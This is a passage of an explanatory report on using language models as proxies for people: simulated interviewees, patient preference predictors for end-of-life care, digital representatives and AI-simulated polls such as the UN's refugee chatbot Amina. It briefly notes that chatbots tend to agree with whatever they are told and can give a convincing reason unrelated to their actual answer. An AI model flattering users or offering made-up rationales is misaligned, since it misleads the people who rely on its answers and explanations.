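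### Simulated interviews

Interviews can expose more of the gaps in a model's knowledge, but in the available comparisons, simulated participants behave fairly similarly to real ones. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared how the two groups reacted to AI interviewers. Repeated questions were the most common problem in both sets of interviews and provoked similar frustration. In both, participants who disclosed little about themselves were especially uncomfortable discussing sensitive topics such as discrimination in detail. Developers could therefore learn a lot about the flaws in an interviewing program from simulated participants, even if the participants' life stories are wrong.

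Synthetic interviews can also pass for real ones. In a test reported in *AgentDoxx* (2026), evaluators tried to tell 50 real interviews from 50 synthetic ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged 70% of the synthetic interviews and 69% of the real ones to be real. Researchers therefore can't rely on reading a transcript to judge whether it represents a group accurately.

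Researchers at the survey company Prolific surveyed and interviewed 996 Americans, then simulated them with increasing detail, up to full interview transcripts. They concluded that even with the added detail, simulations are suitable for exploration but not as a substitute for measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Prolific makes its money by supplying human participants, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

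### People as models expect them to be

A simulated person may seem realistic because the model shares our expectations of other people, which are not always correct. One such expectation is that people act rationally. Someone who maximises expected value would choose a 20% chance of $60, worth $12 on average, over a certain $10, but many people would take the $10.

Across 9,831 pairs of gambles, people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule. The correlation was 0.57 for Llama 3 8B and 0.80 for the larger Llama 3 70B, so greater capability seems to have strengthened the tendency to predict that people follow the rule. All these models date from 2024.

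Assuming that people are rational still helped predict their choices. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.62 with reasoning and 0.47 without it. The predictions also did better than the rational rule itself, so they must have reflected some of the ways people depart from it.

In a second task, people ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Their rankings fitted a model of rational choice almost perfectly. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.97, and at 0.87 when the options were electric shocks. GPT-4o interpreted other people's choices much as people do, but it was far less successful at predicting what people would choose.

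The two tasks are too different to prove that the models share people's mistaken expectations about gambles. Proving it would require asking people to predict the same choices. But earlier research found that people expect others to be less swayed by risk than they really are, an error in the same direction.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that more recent models that reason before answering still behave more rationally than models that don't. In one example, a model told to show fear worked out that gambling was the better option, then declined to gamble because the user wanted it to seem afraid. This is closer to how someone acting afraid might decide than to how a frightened person usually does.

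Without such reasoning, a model can err in the opposite direction. In the security experiment, Wang, Hunt and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 attacked the target it considered most likely to be protected nearly every time, much more often than people did.

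## Studies of choosing on another person's behalf

Some proxies have to act on what they believe about the other person. When a patient is unconscious, a surrogate must decide whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops. The surrogate is usually a spouse or another close relative, and knows about as much about the patient as a household proxy in a survey knows about the person they answer for. But a surrogate's mistake can cause a patient's death, or prolong the life of a patient who would have refused treatment.

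### Predicting a choice and making it

In many countries, surrogates are expected to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in the current circumstances if they had the capacity to decide. The claim is that this is the right decision to make. If nobody can answer the factual question, surrogates usually decide based on the patient's best interests instead.

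People deciding for someone else may not make the choice they predict that person would make. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partner, and to predict what their partner would do. Participants predicted that their partner would choose much as they would, but when deciding for their partner they were more likely to accept a life-saving treatment that could reduce quality of life. Surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* agreed that they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own.

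Most research on surrogates tests only their predictions. An accurate prediction from a relative or a language model answers a factual question, but someone still has to decide whether to act on the prediction.

### How often surrogates predict correctly

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they usually give hypothetical scenarios to people who can still answer. In one scenario, the patient imagines being in a coma after a stroke, on a breathing machine and with little chance of waking. The patient says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer.

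Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would appoint. Surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were also no more accurate than those who had not.

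Later findings on discussion seem to agree. According to *I Wish I Knew*, talking about end-of-life wishes appears only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know what the patient wants. In a study of a diverse group of couples, people who had taken part in advance care planning (recording or discussing wishes about future treatment) did not predict their partner's preferences significantly better than those who had not. Yet the older adults in the mixed methods study said earlier conversations made them confident of deciding correctly. Discussion may therefore raise surrogates' confidence more than their accuracy.

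Surrogates could be less accurate in a real emergency, when they are under stress and may not understand the medical facts. Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect prediction of what someone said last year may not match what they want today.

The same paper describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. On yes/no questions, 68% accuracy is clearly better than tossing a coin, but it may be no better than always giving the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the patient.

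### Two sources of error that also help

Lemay, Pruchno and Feild (2006), in *Accuracy and Bias in Perceptions of Spouses' Life‐Sustaining Medical Treatment Preferences*, asked spouses of patients with end-stage kidney disease to predict whether the patients would want life-sustaining treatment if their health declined in various ways. They studied what the spouses relied on to make these predictions.

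The predictions depended largely on what the spouses themselves wanted for the patient and on what patients typically want. Lemay and colleagues treat both influences as biases, but both also gave the predictions modest accuracy, since either can match what the patient wants.

This projection differs slightly from that of the couples who predicted each other's tastes in consumer products. Those couples could start from their own tastes, whereas the kidney patients' spouses started from what they wanted for the patient. A husband might refuse dialysis for himself but be unable to accept that his wife would refuse it. Spouses who overestimated the patient's wish for treatment, or saw the patient's preferences as close to their own, also reported happier marriages on average. The study can't show whether the mistaken beliefs contributed to happier marriages or resulted from them.

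### What the typical preference can and cannot predict

Suppose that 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 30 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about 70 patients. Compare it with surrogates who are right 68% of the time, both for patients who would refuse and for patients who would accept:

| Who predicts | Right about the 70 who refuse | Right about the 30 who want treatment | Right in total |
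|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that everyone refuses | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Surrogates | 48 | 20 | 68 |

The rule has the higher total, but following it would deny treatment to all 30 patients who want it. The surrogates would give treatment to 20 of them, but also to 22 people who would have refused it. As with reports of benefits, a single accuracy figure does not show this difference.

The best decision can differ from the best prediction because one error may be worse than the other. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment, and withholding it from someone who wants it is three times as bad as giving it to someone who doesn't. Withholding it from everyone does 90 units of harm (30 × 3), while treating everyone does 70. Doctors who knew nothing else should then treat everyone, although most patients would refuse. Withholding treatment would be better only if more than 75% of patients would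 refuse.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a rule of this kind in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios involved familiar situations, such as coma, and were easier to predict.

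The only information the rule used about each patient was the prognosis. In a national survey of 1,311 American adults, 75% said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule fails the other 25% because it predicts refusal for them as well.

The accuracy of always predicting the majority's answer depends on the treatment. Among the older patients in *Older patients and intensive care*, 74.4% would accept admission to intensive care, but only 46.6% would accept artificial nutrition. The prediction would be right for about three quarters of them on intensive care and just over half on nutrition. About half of the patients accepted some of the five measures in the survey and declined others, so assuming that someone is generally for or against treatment would often be wrong too.

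A rule for the whole population can also be less accurate for particular groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. If this reflects what patients want, a rule that predicts refusal will be wrong more often for Black and Hispanic patients. But the paper attributes the difference partly to historical mistrust, so a model trained on medical records could misclassify a patient's distrust of doctors as a wish for every possible treatment.

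### Models that predict patients' choices

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed turning the simple rule into a "patient preference predictor", which would use large surveys to estimate what people demographically similar to the patient want. Critics replied that respecting patients requires evidence about their own values, not those of people like them.

In 2024, the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model further trained on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records or interviews. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the proposal against its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea.

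Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, applied several machine-learning techniques to data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. Earp and colleagues report an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, which the developers described as at least equal to typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy.

A test of GPT-4 produced almost the same number. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used real answers from people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In another experiment, its accuracy rose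 from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

Cheng and colleagues call this result comparable to surrogates' accuracy, but the patients were synthetic, so they had no relatives who could make the same predictions. The 68% accuracy figure for surrogates comes mostly from questions about whether to accept life-saving treatment, not from trade-offs between two treatments. Surrogates scored ten points higher when researchers kept only the easier scenarios, so a difference of two or three points between separate studies means little. A follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, had GPT-4 predict more varied preferences about whether to accept a kidney transplant, but again used synthetic choices.

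*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study with real participants. Fifteen people aged 40 or over trained a GPT-4o agent to make decisions for them about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with 86.7% of the agent's decisions, which is 65 of 75 if everyone completed all five scenarios.

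That figure is not evidence that the agent predicts better than a spouse, because the participants had just told the agent their preferences and the study recruited no relatives to make the same predictions. The first two scenarios also had better prognoses than the other three, so predicting that every participant would accept CPR in those two and refuse it in the rest might have been accurate too.

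*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a less favourable result, on moral choices about which patients should receive a kidney. Researchers showed language models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict others. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained separately for each person on the same 20 examples predicted 82.4% of choices correctly. The examples therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models did not use it. Further training, which Earp and colleagues propose, might work better than putting examples in a prompt.

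None of these tests compares how well a relative and a model predict the same real patient's answers. A fair comparison would do that and include a rule that always gives the typical answer. Researchers would also repeat the questions later to measure how consistent patients are, and report accuracy separately for those who want treatment and those who refuse it.

Earp and colleagues suggest that a language model with 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. They take the figure from Park and colleagues' digital twins, whose accuracy was measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. The surrogates' 68% is simply the share of answers that matched, and on that measure the twins scored about 70%. Many of the questions the twins answered were also not about medicine and had more than two possible answers.

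### The case for predictors and the objections

A predictor could be useful even if it were only as accurate as a relative. HealthDay reports that Wendler and Rid reviewed 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates and found that deciding for a patient often caused distress that lasted for months and sometimes years. Earp and colleagues suggest that surrogates may feel less alone with the decision if they have other evidence of what the patient wanted. This is untested, and a prediction that contradicted a surrogate could add to the distress.

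Other patients have nobody to decide for them. Six of the 15 participants in Sim and colleagues' study could not name a trusted proxy, and NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a prototype intended partly for people who are growing old alone. Their decisions would otherwise probably fall to a doctor or public guardian who may never have met them. Shalowitz and colleagues note that, in several studies, doctors predicted patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates did.

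People could avoid the problem by writing down their wishes in an advance directive. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people don't, and existing directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. Some critics would rather spend money on better directives than on predictors. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of efforts to improve directives have had limited success, and suggest that a predictor could draft a directive for the person to correct while they can still make decisions.

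In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalised predictor of a patient's wishes is unnecessary if the patient's emails or posts contain real evidence of those wishes, because the family can read it directly, with its context. Without such evidence, Marchegiani argues, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want.

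Marchegiani's argument is persuasive for a patient who once wrote that they would never want to live on a ventilator. A search tool would serve that patient's family better than a simulation. But the interviews behind Park and colleagues' digital twins also provided indirect evidence, which made it possible to infer many answers that people had never stated. A model might likewise combine many small clues about a patient that no relative would have time to read. The family would find such an inference harder to check than an email, and nobody has yet shown that clues of this kind predict decisions about life support.

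Another objection is that a prediction shows no understanding of why the patient would make that choice. Earp and colleagues answer that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment is useful even without knowing his reasons. They add that a model could point to evidence, such as an old email about a friend's father who could not speak after a stroke, and the family could judge how relevant it is. The second reply works only if the email exists and influenced the prediction, and a language model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

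Families may find it hard to argue with a computer's numerical prediction of what a patient would want. Earp and colleagues would therefore make predictors optional and leave responsibility with the surrogates and doctors. They also think it could help when a prediction disagrees with a surrogate, because a son might notice that he is thinking of his own grief or the cost of care. But pressure to accept the prediction could also make him give up a correct belief about his mother.

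Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a model's prediction about an unconscious patient, but the same is true of a relative's prediction. Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictors on hypothetical scenarios and on people who are about to lose the capacity to decide. They also say that a predictor should identify the treatment most consistent with the patient's deeper values, not the choice the patient would make. For example, it should not recommend against an injection just because the patient was terrified of needles. This makes testing harder, because a patient's stated choice can only show whether the model predicted that choice. Someone still has to judge, rather than predict, whether the choice came from the patient's values or from fear.

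### Representatives in group decisions

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to stand in for individual members of a group seeking consensus. In the procedure, three to five people in the UK each write an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Another language model, the mediator, drafts a statement that they might all accept. Each person then criticises the draft, and the mediator revises it.

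Jarrett and colleagues judge a representative by how much replacing the real person with it changes what each participant gains from the final outcome. Representation is better when the largest such change, across the decision procedures considered, is smaller. They argue that requiring the representative to write exactly what the person would have written is too strict, because two differently worded criticisms may lead to the same final statement. Comparing single contributions can also be too lenient, because small errors may grow as the discussion continues. They conclude that training models for this role is feasible.

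This measure can miss the loss of a minority view. Suppose five people vote under majority rule, four in favour and one against. If the dissenter's representative votes in favour, the proposal still passes, so the representative gets a perfect score. If the rule required unanimity, the same mistake would change the outcome. The measure therefore detects such mistakes only if researchers include procedures in which one dissenter can change the outcome. Researchers could also report how often representatives correctly state the opinions of people who disagree with the rest of their group.

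Gudiño and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, compared models' predictions with people's own choices. Volunteers had chosen among 67 policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers trained six models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on some of these choices and tested them on others.

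The models predicted individuals' choices better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. They must therefore have captured some of the ways people depart from their own side's programme, which is encouraging for people with unusual combinations of views. But the bundle rule is a low standard. A harder one to beat would be always predicting the policy that most participants preferred, or that most participants on the same side preferred.

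The 2026 version of *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* reports that adding model predictions to a random sample of participants gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. The group was the study's volunteers, not Brazil's voters. The overall estimate can improve even if predictions are worse for people who hold minority views.

Simulated voters can reverse a result if each one votes as most people with the same profile would. Suppose that 100 people vote on a proposal. Sixty of them share one profile, and 55% of this group support the proposal. The other 40 share another profile, and 10% of them support it. The proposal has 37 supporters, 33 from the first group and 4 from the second, so it would fail by 63 to 37. But all 60 simulated voters in the first group vote for it and all 40 in the second vote against it, so it passes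 by 60 to 40.

Adding up each voter's probability of support instead of predicted votes, using 0.55 for the first group and 0.1 for the second, gives the correct total of 37. Finding a consensus takes more than this count, because a representative also has to write the objections of the particular person it represents.

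## Language models used in polling and public consultation

The models in the experiments on group decisions stood in for volunteers, and no real policy depended on what they wrote. But since 2025, several organisations have publicly presented simulated answers as the views of refugees or of Americans in general. These cases show how organisations use the technology and what objections or harm follow. They can't show how often the answers are wrong, because most cases become known only when someone complains or a company advertises a success, and nobody keeps count of the others.

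### Simulated refugees at the United Nations University

In May 2025, a research centre at the United Nations University presented two video chatbots. Amina plays a Sudanese woman in the Metche refugee camp in Chad. Abdalla plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the Sudanese army.

Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, explains that a separate AI agent first collected material for each character, including dozens of surveys and reports, folklore, local news and social media posts. When someone asks Amina a question, the system finds the most relevant passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. According to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025), the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and Abdalla began as a project in a class that Albrecht taught. Albrecht suggests that aid workers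 could use a chatbot like Amina to find out what refugees need and quickly make a case to donors about whom to help first.

Albrecht tested Amina with 20 questions from four surveys outside its collection, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among refugees. Amina got 16 right, or 80%.

That figure is much less impressive than it sounds. Twelve of the 20 questions were yes/no, and the correct answer to ten of them was yes. Amina answered yes to ten and was unsure about the other two. It got eight of the 12 right, while a chatbot that always answered yes would have got ten.

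Amina got the other eight questions right, but some of them were easy. When asked which of four dangers it had met on the way to Chad, it named three. Albrecht counted this as correct because one of the three, physical assault, was the most common answer, given by 36% of refugees. Two of the 20 questions asked whether most of the refugees were women and children. Both times Amina replied that nearly 90% were, which is the survey's figure and one that most refugees wouldn't quote. The model presumably got the number from another report or its training data.

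Two of the four errors were about education. Amina answered that it had been to school, although 77% of the women had not. It also answered that its children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, although 54% of households said theirs had not. An aid worker who relied on these answers might hand out written instructions that many of the women could not read.

Even a correct answer represents only some of the refugees. The chatbot Amina said it had borrowed money, as 58% of them had, but a single character can't also represent the 42% who had not. Albrecht describes the test as preliminary and notes that the chatbot may answer a repeated question differently.

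Albrecht judged Abdalla, the simulated commander, only by reading its conversations, and did not compare it with any real commander. In one conversation, Albrecht passed remarks between Abdalla and another character, and the two agreed on the importance of education and protecting women and children. Albrecht suggests that such dialogues could reveal common ground. But the same system wrote both sides, and chatbots tend to agree with whatever they are told. Human Rights Watch and others have called the Rapid Support Forces' actions crimes against humanity, so a mediator who practised with Abdalla might expect far more cooperation than a real commander would offer.

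Albrecht recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review the chatbot Amina and have the power to approve or change it. Apparently none had done so before it went online. An adviser who used to work for Doctors Without Borders helped with the project, but the paper mentions no refugees who did.

Aid workers and mediators raised the same concern at a workshop that introduced the chatbots. Albrecht (2025) reports in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* that one participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones can tell their own stories. Others worried that the characters would play down real suffering. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* publicized the project more widely in July, and its reporter found the answers generic and stilted. Albrecht and a colleague told the reporter that they had wanted to start a conversation.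 Albrecht (2025) stresses that such characters are not ready for use and should not replace contact with refugees.

Liberty in North Korea, a charity that works with North Korean refugees, states in its *AI Policy* that it does not use AI to simulate first-hand experiences or refugee stories.

### A poll with no respondents

In March 2026, the American non-profit Heartland Forward launched a campaign to reduce deaths among pregnant women and new mothers. Heartland Forward (2026) announced "a clear national mandate" for reform, reporting that 88% of Americans called maternal mortality a serious problem. The 88% came from the answers of artificial people, which a company called Aaru builds from demographic and behavioural data. The press release explained near the end that Aaru had done the research using "simulation-based polling".

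Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) covered the campaign and reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, without at first mentioning that the people were simulated. After criticism, Axios added the words "an AI simulation research firm" and an editor's note about the change. Weatherby and Recht wrote in their *New York Times* essay *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that the findings were made up.

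Axios's readers were misled about whether anyone had been asked, which is a harm even if the percentage was right, and it may have been wrong. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) gives the share who trust physicians as 52.6% and nurses as 52.1%, so if either figure is three points too high, the true share is a minority.

The same document reports that nearly 60% of "respondents" said they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated respondents have no pregnancies or relatives, so this figure is an estimate of how common such experiences are, worded as if people had described their own. The press release also claims that support holds across political lines, but party is not among the characteristics it lists for the groups in the study. The poll document claims that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to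 bias, which contradicts most of the research on simulated respondents.

Four months later, the campaign commissioned a poll of 1,001 registered voters. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 77% of them said maternal health in America needs to improve, and 86% said so after hearing some facts about it. Thirteen of the 15 policies the pollster asked about each had support from at least 80%. So the simulation was probably right that most Americans support action on maternal health. But the simulation and the poll used different questions and populations, so comparing them can't show how accurate the simulation's percentages were. The campaign also wants to demonstrate public support, so it is not an independent judge of either.

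Other pollsters have mixed simulated respondents with real ones. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* describes a survey in which the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 people. If half of the people and all of the agents supported a proposal, the combined figure would be 62%. Counting the agents as respondents would also reduce the margin of error, under the usual formula, from 5.1 points to 4.4, although the pollster had not interviewed any more people. Even the co-founder of Electric Twin, which sells simulated audiences, did not think this approach particularly defensible.

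The website FiftyPlusOne, which averages election polls, excludes polls with any simulated respondents. Its *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) gives a reason of principle and a statistical one. Simulations that learn from the same text and earlier polls are likely to share mistakes, which averaging can't remove. If pollsters adjust their surveys to match simulations, and companies build simulations from those surveys, both could drift away from what people think.

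Simulated polls are different from fraudulent ones. In August 2026, the Associated Press investigated fake election polls from a company called Median Strategies (published by PBS News as *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*). FiftyPlusOne and the *New York Times* had already left a Median poll out of their data because it lacked basic information about its methods. Requiring this information can exclude a careless fraud, but a simulated poll that fully described its methods would meet the requirement, so FiftyPlusOne needs a separate rule for simulations.

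### Political and commercial uses

Much of the use of language models in politics is not public. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, cites a report in *The Spectator* that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. Jon Nash, co-founder of the opinion research company Prime Radiant, told Key that the company was building a tool for a British mayoral election. Canvassers could ask it which topics to raise on each street.

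If the suggestions are wrong, a canvasser may waste an evening, but the person who opens the door can still correct the mistake. Using simulations to choose a policy is riskier. Nash told Key that policymakers have little interest in synthetic data because it lacks credibility. Key suggests that ministers might still want to use it to test ideas they don't want leaked. This would spare a government some embarrassing reversals, but the public could not object to ideas it didn't know were being tested.

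Simulated voters may also complain too little. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin that early experiments had reportedly failed to make them as racist, sexist or negative as real people. If this second-hand account is right, a minister who tests an unpopular budget on simulated voters could get a misleadingly mild reaction.

Companies have a simpler problem, because they mainly need to know what will sell. In one of the most favourable commercial studies, by Maier, Aslak and colleagues, simulated ratings ranked personal-care products nearly as reliably as people's own ratings did. The consultancy PyMC Labs ran the study with Colgate-Palmolive, which makes such products. Both had an interest in a good result, but a comparison with real people's answers is much stronger evidence than a company's assurance that its method works.

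Ben Warner, Electric Twin's co-founder, told Silver Bulletin that academics' failures don't show that companies' more elaborate systems fail too. His company averages predictions from several models and prompts, and in a comparison Warner supplied, it reproduced survey results more accurately than a method from a recent academic paper. That comparison is a fair reason not to judge every product by the simplest prompts. But a company can choose which comparisons to share, so a buyer would need a comparison that uses questions the buyer has picked. Warner also said that asking people how they will vote is probably more accurate than predicting their votes from other data.

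### What professional standards require

In May 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, published a task force report on AI, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). The opinions in it are the task force's own. The report ranks drafting questions among the less risky uses of AI, because people usually review the draft before anyone answers it, and collecting data among the riskiest. Simulated answers pose "particularly serious validity and disclosure risks" unless researchers use them only for clearly labelled pretests, pilot work or exploration.

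The task force would require researchers to disclose what they used AI for, how many human respondents they had, and how people checked the results. Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation and called Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate", but its poll document gives no figures to support this and does not state that the number of human respondents was zero. The Public Sentiment Institute's survey does better on disclosing the number of human respondents, since readers could learn that 373 people took part.

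Rothschild and colleagues also warn against assuming that a model that does well at one task will do well at another, or will keep doing well over time. A successful test on opinions about toothpaste would therefore not justify using the same system to report views on abortion. They wrote their advice for people who design and interpret surveys, and explicitly not for companies that sell simulations.

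Surveys that use human proxies go further than these requirements in one respect, because they record who answered for each person. Without that record, Martin and Baumberg Geiger could not have measured how much of the Labour Force Survey comes from proxies, and Triplett could not have excluded the partners' reports and recalculated arts attendance. A survey that includes simulated respondents could mark each of their answers in the same way. Anyone could then remove those answers and see how the results change, which isn't possible when a survey reports only the total number of human respondents.

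Labeling simulated answers as simulated makes them easier to evaluate. But in a statement about fabricated data, AAPOR describes legitimate polls as based on responses from the public. By that standard, a fully simulated survey is a prediction of a poll, even when it is labeled accurately.

### Why an accurate proxy can still lack authority

Suppose a council wants to move a bus route and asks a model which of two streets residents prefer. The model correctly estimates that 70% prefer the first street, which gives the council the information a survey would have provided. But at a public meeting, a resident could also have pointed out that neither route stops at the dialysis clinic and asked why the council had ruled out a third street. A year later, the same resident could return and demand to know why the new bus never arrives on time.

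A model might have thought of the dialysis clinic too. Objections are partly information, so a council would be sensible to collect as many as it can before the meeting. But the council doesn't owe a simulated resident an answer, and a simulated resident can't vote against councillors who ignore its objection.

Human representatives do not get their authority from accuracy either. Surrogates chosen by patients predict their wishes no more accurately than those appointed by law, but they have the right to decide because the patient chose them. The elected representatives in Walgrave's study were poor judges of public opinion, but their authority comes from voters, who chose them and can remove them. A model that estimated public opinion better than they do would be useful for advising them, but its accuracy would not give it the right to replace them.

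Human proxies in surveys don't need authority to agree to things on another person's behalf, because they only supply information. A mother can report how many hours her son worked without being chosen to represent him. Permission can still matter, as it did to the transgender people who objected to household members reporting their gender identity, but the survey does not treat a proxy's answer as the other person's agreement to anything. Heartland Forward came closer to treating simulated answers as agreement when it described them as a national mandate.

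Ordinary polls don't meet the standard of a public meeting either. The pollster writes the questions, and respondents have no right to a reply. The argument about authority is therefore much stronger against simulated consultation than against a clearly labelled simulated poll. Some pollsters would not accept that distinction. FiftyPlusOne argues that polls are a way of talking to voters, and cites the political scientist Sidney Verba's view that they give everyone an equal chance to take part. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) similarly argues that asking real people would remain the point of polling even if AI became better at imitating their answers.

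A simulation can inform a decision without claiming authority if someone accountable still makes the decision. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes this arrangement for courts, which often have to judge what a reasonable person would have done or understood. Across nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, models reproduced the results of three published studies of how ordinary people judge such questions, including some results that contradict legal textbooks. The models were better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. Under Arbel's proposal, judges would still decide cases, but they could consult simulated people much as they consult a dictionary, and would have to explain any departure from the simulated answers.

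A community might also give a model some authority by agreeing to let it speak. Albrecht proposes having refugee-led organisations approve Amina for this purpose. But approving a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing with what it later tells a donor about a question nobody had foreseen. The refugees would need to see what it had said in their name and be able to withdraw their approval. An organisation can't consent for every refugee, any more than one refugee can. Still, its members can challenge its leaders, which they can't do with a chatbot that outsiders control.

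### Groups that would otherwise go unheard

The best reply to these objections is that real consultation often leaves people out. Morris and colleagues estimate that only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans answer pollsters' calls and texts. In a war or an epidemic, it may be impossible to ask anyone. Albrecht argues that simulated answers may then be better than no data. He also points out that even when aid agencies can hold interviews, refugees may say whatever seems most likely to bring help, and untrained interpreters may distort their answers.

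But Amina is a poor example of a model speaking for a group without a voice. Albrecht built it partly from surveys of refugees and tested it on four more surveys, which means many refugees in Chad had already answered questions. A model is likely to be most accurate about groups that researchers have often interviewed, and least accurate and hardest to check about groups they have never reached.

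Old surveys can still help with a new question. In the first days of an Ebola outbreak, last year's survey answers about burials and clinics might help a health agency avoid a serious mistake. A model could find and combine that evidence quickly. But the agency may be better off reading the survey reports directly than asking the model to answer as a villager, because the reports give dates and sample sizes.

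Researchers can sometimes get data without a language model. One of the surveys that Albrecht used found that 64% of refugee households in Chad had family members still in Sudan. If researchers can't reach people in Sudan, they could ask their relatives in Chad, some of whom may be in contact with them. Those answers would be proxy reports, with the errors that proxies make, but relatives might know about a road that closed yesterday. They could also object to how an aid agency uses their answers.

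A simulated answer can be worse than none if people trust it too much. An agency that knows it lacks information may send a mixture of supplies, or send someone to find out, but it may do neither if it has a precise but wrong percentage. MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues, in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*, warn that a confident but wrong simulation "launders a bad guess into an official-looking number". A model can also miss a change of opinion. Nate Silver, the founder of Silver Bulletin, gives the example of young Black men who voted for Trump. A model might estimate their views reasonably well from past data, but a campaign would have to reach some of them to learn that they had changed their minds.

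MacLennan and colleagues want to find out how accurate models are before aid agencies rely on them. In August 2026, UN agencies, the World Bank and Stanford University launched SimulacraBench, a competition to predict answers from four unpublished UN surveys covering tens of thousands of people in 15 countries. Competitors submit their programs without seeing the answers, so a model can't score well by memorizing published results. The scoring also rewards models whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, so predictions made with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time.

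This is a far better test than Amina's 20 questions. A model that passed it could help agencies fill in skipped answers or decide which community to visit next. But a high score on this or any other test against survey answers would not show that the model is equally accurate about people the surveys never reached.

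## Combining model answers with a sample of real answers

A competition like SimulacraBench can show how wrong a model tends to be, but an agency with a new question still has to decide how to use the model's answer. One option is to ask a modest number of real people the same question, measure the model's error on this validation sample, and subtract that error from the model's answer. Researchers have long corrected human proxies in a similar way.

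### What a million simulated respondents are worth

Suppose half of a population would say yes to a question, but 58% of a model's simulated respondents do. The model's bias is 8 percentage points. With *m* simulated respondents, the average squared error is roughly

0.08² + 0.25/*m*

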